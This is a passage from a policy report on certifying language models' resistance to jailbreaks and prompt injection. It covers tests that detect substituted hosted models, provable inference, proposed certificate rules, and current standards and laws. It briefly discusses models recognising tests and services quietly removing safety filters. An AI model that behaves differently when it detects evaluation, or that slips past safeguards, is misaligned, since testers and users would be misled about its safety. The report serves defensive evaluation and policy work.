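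Chance alone would produce such a gap about 14% of the time, so the tester cannot conclude that the models differ. With 20 answers from each model and the same proportions, that probability would be far below one in 1,000.

Gao and colleagues applied this idea to longer answers by counting the positions where two answers matched. In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected compressed or watermarked models a median of 77.4% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. They then tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released weights, and each check cost less than $1. The paper discloses that co-author Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed.

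A service that gives different answers isn't necessarily less safe, and one that passes the test may still have different safeguards. If the prompts only ask a model to continue Wikipedia articles, the test won't detect that the host has removed a filter for questions about weapons. Robustness testers should therefore include harmful requests, especially ones that the model refuses only some of the time. *Real Money, Fake Models* uses two sets of harmful requests, and cautions that passing the test doesn't certify that a service is genuine.

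Outsiders have no reference copy of a closed model. They can compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's own API, the API's current answers with ones they saved earlier, or a known test account's answers with those given to ordinary accounts. But if the developer served the same substitute to everyone from the start, none of these comparisons would reveal it.

Testers can now afford to repeat such checks often. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* estimates that its method costs $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the answers and costs a thirtieth as much as the next-best method of that kind. The method looks for prompts on which even a tiny change to the model greatly changes the answers. But a daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about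 18 false alarms a year on an unchanged model, so an alarm should lead to a second check before anyone withdraws a certificate.

### Proving which weights ran

Hardware attestation offers stronger evidence. As in the enclave trial with Google's model, a chip signs a fingerprint of what it has loaded, and outsiders compare that fingerprint with the tested version's. Each answer must also be tied to that chip, or the developer could attest one machine and answer from another. In the Google trial, staff time was a bigger obstacle than computing. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that users must still trust the chip maker's keys and software, and that the method depends on particular graphics chips and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

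A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the chip. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. After each answer, it can compute a proof that those weights produced the answer, and anyone can check the proof against the commitment. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a system of this kind, FlashProve, on November 2. The main published systems still have serious limits:

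| System | Model | Cost | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 70–95 times ordinary running | Handles 1,024 tokens at a time and normally checks only one token of the answer |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 41–50 times ordinary running; 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens | Would reveal closed weights after about 20,000 proofs |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 450 seconds on a graphics card per proof | Checks random parts of the computation and can accept an answer when nearly half of it is wrong |

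Pogorelec (2026) reports FlashProve's overhead in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and Solberg (2026) describes its limits in *Sable*. The overhead figures for different systems use different baselines, so they are only roughly comparable. Progress has been fast, though. *DiFR* (2025) cited an earlier system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, whereas Sable needs about 0.02 seconds per token for a much larger one.

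FlashProve and Sable also require a changed model. They replace the original with a version that uses only whole numbers, because rounding in the arithmetic of ordinary services can vary from run to run. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The developer would have to serve this version to the public, and testers would have to attack it too, because a jailbreak that fails on one version may work on the other. Song's system avoids this problem by checking the model the service actually runs, but it allows more errors.

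The developer would need to prove only a random sample of its answers. Suppose it secretly uses another model for 1% of answers. An inspector who demands proofs for 300 answers picked at random has a 95% chance of including at least one from the other model. At Sable's price, the 300 proofs would cost about $19. The developer would have to record all its answers before it learned which ones the inspector had picked.

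A proof about the weights doesn't cover the rest of the product. Song's first version leaves out separate filters, though a developer could commit to those as additional models. Account monitoring would be harder to cover. A proof also can't show whether a model recognised a test, because the same weights run whether or not it did.

### Rules a standard could adopt

A certificate should name the exact configuration the testers attacked, not just the product. That means the dated version of the weights, the filters, the hidden instructions, the reasoning setting, the available tools, the platform and the type of account. The hosting company Replicate already identifies each deployment by a code calculated from its contents, so a tester can later request the same one. A developer could publish such codes for its weights and filters without revealing either, though only an inspector with access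 to the weights and filters could check the codes.

Testers should run at least part of every test through ordinary accounts that they open without telling the developer, on each platform the certificate covers. If the results differ from those for the version the developer submitted, the published score should come from the ordinary accounts. Testers who can see the model's reasoning should also report in how many runs it mentioned a test, and give the results with and without those runs.

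Abraham and Bucknall propose different requirements for three kinds of change after the test. A large change in abilities or refusals would require a full new evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as a filter would require disclosure. Disclosure alone is too weak for a robustness certificate, because a small change to a filter can let through an attack that it used to stop. If a filter changes or the developer adds new hidden instructions or tools, testers should at least have to rerun the old attacks and try some new ones, and part of this repeat test should stay secret. If the attack success rate rose by more than a stated amount, a full retest would follow.

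These rules should not delay repairs the way FIPS 140 validation can. A developer that finds a jailbreak should be able to fix its filter the same day. The certificate would then carry a public note that the product had changed, and would lapse if testers did not check the new version within, say, two weeks.

Every certificate also needs an expiry date. Three months would be a reasonable starting point for a hosted model, but the certificate should expire sooner if the developer retires the tested version or someone publishes a new kind of attack that works on it.

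## What do standards bodies and laws require so far?

By December 2026, standards bodies had published a lot of advice on how to plan and report tests of language models, but little on how well a model must resist attack. Laws in Europe and the United States mostly require developers to write safety plans and follow them.

### Guidance on how to test

NIST has written much of the advice so far, all of it voluntary. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The guide covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. It does not cover testing by teams of human attackers, though NIST expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later.

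In August, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presented a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this approach with one-size-fits-all tests. A hospital and a bank have good reasons to test different things, but if every laboratory designs its own test, buyers can't compare the scores as they can crash-test ratings.

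A third document, NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), outlines a standard that would define terms and help organisations choose suitable methods. NIST plans to submit the full draft to the American committee that takes part in ISO/IEC's work on AI. If ISO/IEC take it up, NIST will have no more say over the result than any other contributor.

The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is meant for outside testers, but it excludes red-team testing, including even automated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. Some of its advice would still help a robustness tester, such as checking an automated judge against human judgements on a representative sample and recording every change made while tuning a test.

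ISO/IEC's best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, lets a company earn a certificate for how it manages AI, including how it assigns responsibility and assesses risks. A developer could hold this certificate and still sell a model that is easy to jailbreak. EN 304 223, from the European standards body ETSI, deals with security more directly. It requires developers to test models for security before release and recommends independent testers, but it doesn't specify which attacks to use or what result counts as a pass.

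Two other European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. A company that follows one of these standards is legally presumed to meet the matching parts of the Act. The standards cover "high-risk" uses such as hiring, not general-purpose language models in themselves. The two bodies missed their original 2025 deadline.

Companies have also started to write criteria that outsiders could check. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched the Appia Foundation in June to turn international standards into specifications for assessing AI products. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes this as a missing layer of trust. According to Nemko Digital, which is a member, Appia's members include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and the members write the specifications. Appia will therefore need to show that buyers and testers have real influence, as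 AMTSO did when NSS Labs challenged its anti-malware standard.

### A test that produces a grade

The World Digital Technology Academy's *Large Language Model Security Testing Method* (2024) goes much further than these documents. It sorts attacks into four classes and combines the test results into a grade. All the lead authors worked for Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, though people from OpenAI and Anthropic helped chair the working group.

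| Class | What the attacker uses | Example weight for a closed model | Example weight for an open model | Minimum number of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, random | Ordinary questions in varied wordings | 40% | 40% | 450 |
| L2, blind-box | Known attack techniques | 40% | 40% | 450 |
| L3, black-box | The model's replies, or attacks developed on open models | 20% | 10% | 100 |
| L4, white-box | The model's weights and gradients | 0% | 10% | 100 |

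The tester finds the attack success rate for each class, takes the weighted average and subtracts it from 100%. A score of 90 to 100 is "outstanding", 80 to 90 "good", 60 to 80 "qualified" and anything lower "normal".

The example weights can make closed models look more resistant to attack than they are. A model that resists every L1 and L2 attack but fails against every L3 attack would score 80, on the border between "qualified" and "good", even though any attacker who adapted to its replies would succeed. Ordinary questions count for twice as much as these adaptive attacks. Because the weights are only examples, two laboratories could give the same model different grades.

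The required number of attacks is too small for the precision that the standard asks for. It wants the measured success rate to be within 20% of the true one, with 95% confidence. The usual formula for the number of attacks is

*z*² × *R* × (1 − *R*) / *E*²,

where *R* is the success rate, *E* is the acceptable error and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For a success rate of 10% and an error of two percentage points, this gives about 864 attacks. The standard's own table gives 643, which would provide only about 91% confidence. With the minimum of 100 L3 attacks, a measured rate of 10% could plausibly be anything from about 4% to 16%.

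The standard measures how often a model declines risky prompts, but this does not affect the grade. It does not test harmless requests, so over-refusing does not lower a model's grade. It leaves the definition of harm to local law and culture and does not require an outside tester. Still, it shows that a committee can agree on attack classes, a formula and grades. The grades would be more meaningful if the standard fixed the weights and gave more weight to adaptive attacks.

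China's government has set pass marks, though mainly for ordinary questions. Under a 2024 technical document, TC260-003, a chatbot must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 test questions. It must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The company may do the testing itself. The rules cover political content as well as safety, so other countries would not want to copy the questions. But the rules also limit over-refusal, which the World Digital Technology Academy's standard does not.

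### Europe's duty to attack the model

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to carry out and document adversarial testing, which means deliberately attacking the model. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The testing must use standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, but the Act names no protocol and sets no limit on how often attacks may succeed. Developers may also do the testing themselves.

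Article 92 of the Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Unlike most testers, the Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means, including to source code. It can use these powers if a developer's documents aren't enough to determine whether the model complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

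Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter requires safeguards to be robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking, but sets no numerical threshold. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the code also requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal validity (the results follow from the test) and external validity (the results hold outside it).

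The code normally requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators alongside their own staff. A signatory can skip this if the new model is similarly safe to one that has already gone through the process, or if it looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. Under the code, signatories should also give some outside evaluators free access after release, including to versions with the fewest safeguards, and should not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. This is close to the safe harbour that researchers have proposed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

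A separate part of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to alter their behaviour. This covers a language model when a company builds it into, for example, a system for screening job applicants. For most of these uses, the maker checks its own compliance. The requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, partly because the standards weren't ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to delay them until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

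### Audits in the American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing those risks. A developer can comply with the reporting requirement by stating that it used none. The law covers harms such as mass casualties, so it would not cover a prompt injection that empties one user's bank account.

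New York's RAISE Act will be similar when it takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the state's financial regulator can write detailed rules, which could eventually cover testing in more detail. The legislature has already weakened the act. Negotiators removed an early version's requirement for outside audits after heavy industry lobbying, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

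Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require an independent audit of large AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 1, 2028, an auditor with technical expertise must audit each large developer every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the threshold for a large developer at $500 million in revenue the previous year. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

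This is a real duty to give access, but it may not help much with jailbreaks, because the auditor checks whether the developer followed the law and its own safety plan. If the plan promised to try five well-known jailbreaks before each release, the auditor could confirm that the developer had tried all five, and the model could still fail against a sixth. The state may also not see the full findings. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted audit report, although the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

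### Federal measures

No federal law requires robustness testing of language models in general. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process as a licensing scheme.

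The process measures what a model can do, not how well its safeguards hold. Its full rules are also not public. The White House said on August 3 that the voluntary framework was final, but *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that it had disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) later found that the framework was still unpublished.

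The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes involving federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money. Classifying the test questions makes sense, but the reason for keeping the procedure secret is less clear. The process is voluntary, but Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warns that companies could come to treat it as expected of them.

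Members of Congress from both parties have proposed a stronger system in the FRONTIER Act. The July version would make the largest developers hire outside verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The verifiers could see unredacted records at any time and would have 72 hours to report a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The government could then suspend the model.

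Under the bill, verifiers would also apply a sort of pass mark by assessing whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree, because there is no common scale for comparing a chatbot's benefits with the chance of a mass killing. The developer would also hire its own verifier. Congress's audit office would report each year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry, but unlike the Gujarat trial, the bill would not assign them at random.

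The FRONTIER Act went to committee on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version of the FRONTIER Act, with the full text still to come, according to Targeted News Service. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress begins in January will expire. The July version of the act would also override state rules on these subjects, including the Illinois audit, if it became law.

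The table compares the main documents. "Access" means a duty on the developer to let someone else examine the model or its records.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Names a test method? | Sets a pass mark? | Requires an outside tester? | Requires access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft, voluntary | Good practice for automated benchmarks | No | No | No |
| NIST testing outline | Outline for a later draft | No | No | No | No |
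| TEVV-Athlon | Draft, voluntary | A method for designing tests | No | No | No |
| International network's guide | Published, voluntary | Good practice for automated tests, excluding attacks on safeguards | No | No | No |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published, voluntary | No | No | Recommends one | No |
| World Digital Technology Academy standard | Published, voluntary | Yes | Grades, with no consequences | No | No |
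| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Adversarial testing, with no protocol | No | No | Yes, if the Commission demands it |
| EU Code of Practice | In use, voluntary to sign | In general terms | "Sufficiently robust" | Usually | Yes, for evaluators |
| California SB 53 | In force | No | No | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | No | No | No | No |
| Illinois act | From January 2027; audits from 2028 | No | No | An auditor, who need not attack the model | Yes, to records the audit needs |
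| Executive order | In force, voluntary | Classified, for cyber abilities | Classified threshold for abilities | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Proposed | No | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Yes, for the largest developers | Yes |

### Why rules about process come first

In its outline, NIST says it proposes a framework instead of a specific test because the field is changing too fast. It adds that results are often probabilities that apply only for a time, and that some goals, such as "secure", are too vague to measure. NIST also notes that testing only the model would miss weaknesses in the infrastructure around it.

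Standards committees can also agree on process more easily than on a pass mark. They work by consensus, and companies with very different products can all accept a duty to document their tests. A pass mark is harder to agree on because some companies would meet it and others would not. To set one for jailbreaks, a committee would have to settle the list of requests, the number of tries, the attacker's budget and who or what judges whether an attack succeeded, and a developer could gain or lose from each choice.

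Process rules make failures easier to trace, because a regulator that knows what a developer tested can ask why the developer missed an attack. But a developer can follow the process perfectly and still release a model that resists attack poorly.

### Wait, or set a minimum now?

The best argument for waiting is that an unreliable score can do more harm than no score. Developers would train their models to pass the official test, and buyers might trust a certificate that covered only old attacks. A rule could be hard to change once companies had invested in meeting it. Certification under FIPS 140 can leave users choosing between an approved product and a patched one. If the judge makes many mistakes, as in the MLCommons benchmark, a regulator could punish the wrong company.

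Those who want a minimum standard now can reply that attackers will keep finding new methods, so if a standard has to wait until the field is stable, there may never be one. Meanwhile, people are using models that fail against attacks other developers learned to stop long ago.

How precise the measurement must be depends on where the pass mark is. Suppose a judge counts 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and misses 23.6% of real successes, the overall error rates FAR.AI found for its own judge. If attacks succeed 99% of the time against one model and 1% against another, the measured rates would be about 76% and 3%, which are easy to tell apart. But if the true rates are 1% and 3%, the measured rates would be about 3% and 4.5%, and a test with a few hundred attacks could easily rank the two models in the wrong order.

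Regulators therefore have strong reasons to wait before requiring detailed ratings, but only weak reasons to delay a low minimum standard. A regulator could reasonably require that known, reusable jailbreaks fail most of the time on requests for help with weapons, which is roughly the aim of FAR.AI's Minimal Standard. It should publish the exact number of attempts, limit how often models refuse harmless requests, and review the rule every few months.

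### Buyers, insurers and courts

A voluntary standard can still be effective if large customers insist on it. Governments can make a test a condition of sale without passing a law that covers everyone. In the United States, a 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, M-25-21, requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before they use it. If an agency can't examine the model itself, it may send queries and observe the answers. The memorandum sets no success rate for jailbreaks or prompt injections. A requirement that suppliers meet FAR.AI's standard is only a proposal.

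NIST's AI Technology Evaluation could help agencies compare models if NIST added a robustness test. States could also use their buying power. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would override state safety laws but not state procurement rules.

Insurers have funded a testing organisation before. In 1893 William Merrill, an electrical inspector, went to Chicago to examine wiring at the World's Fair, where insurers were worried about fire. The next year he used insurers' money to set up the laboratory that became UL. Insurers paid for fire damage, so they had a reason to find out which products caused fires, and they could charge more for buildings that used untested equipment. This gave manufacturers who wanted to sell to insured customers a reason to submit their products for testing.

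Something similar has begun for AI on a small scale. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, links insurance for AI agents to its own standard, AIUC-1, which includes adversarial testing. The standard covers products that businesses build with language models, so it puts only indirect pressure on the models' developers. Appia's founding members also include insurers, according to Nemko Digital, but those insurers have not yet made cover depend on its specifications. Other insurers are starting to avoid the risk. Since January 2026, standard policy wording from the data company Verisk has allowed American insurers to exclude claims involving generative AI.

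Insurers' caution makes sense, because attacks on AI can cause many losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million to a prompt injection. It should expect to pay about $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, as fires in separate buildings mostly are, it will rarely pay more than $20 million. But if all the businesses use the same model and one attack works on all of them, the insurer might pay nothing for 99 years and $1 billion in the hundredth. The average is the same, but a small insurer would go bankrupt.

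Liability gives developers a more direct reason to care about attacks, because a court can make them pay for harm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that a defect in the product caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The maker's liability doesn't shrink just because someone else, such as a hacker, helped cause the harm. This could matter in cases of prompt injection, though the directive does not cover purely financial losses.

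American courts are already hearing claims about chatbots. In 2025 the parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that its safeguards had failed. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued, among other things, that he had broken its terms by getting around those safeguards. To weigh this kind of argument, a court needs to know how easily an ordinary user could get around the safeguards. A published standard would help, although courts usually treat meeting an industry standard as evidence of reasonable care rather than proof of it.

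Congress could make the duty clearer. A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If it passed without a robustness standard, judges and juries would have to decide case by case how well a careful developer's models should resist attack.
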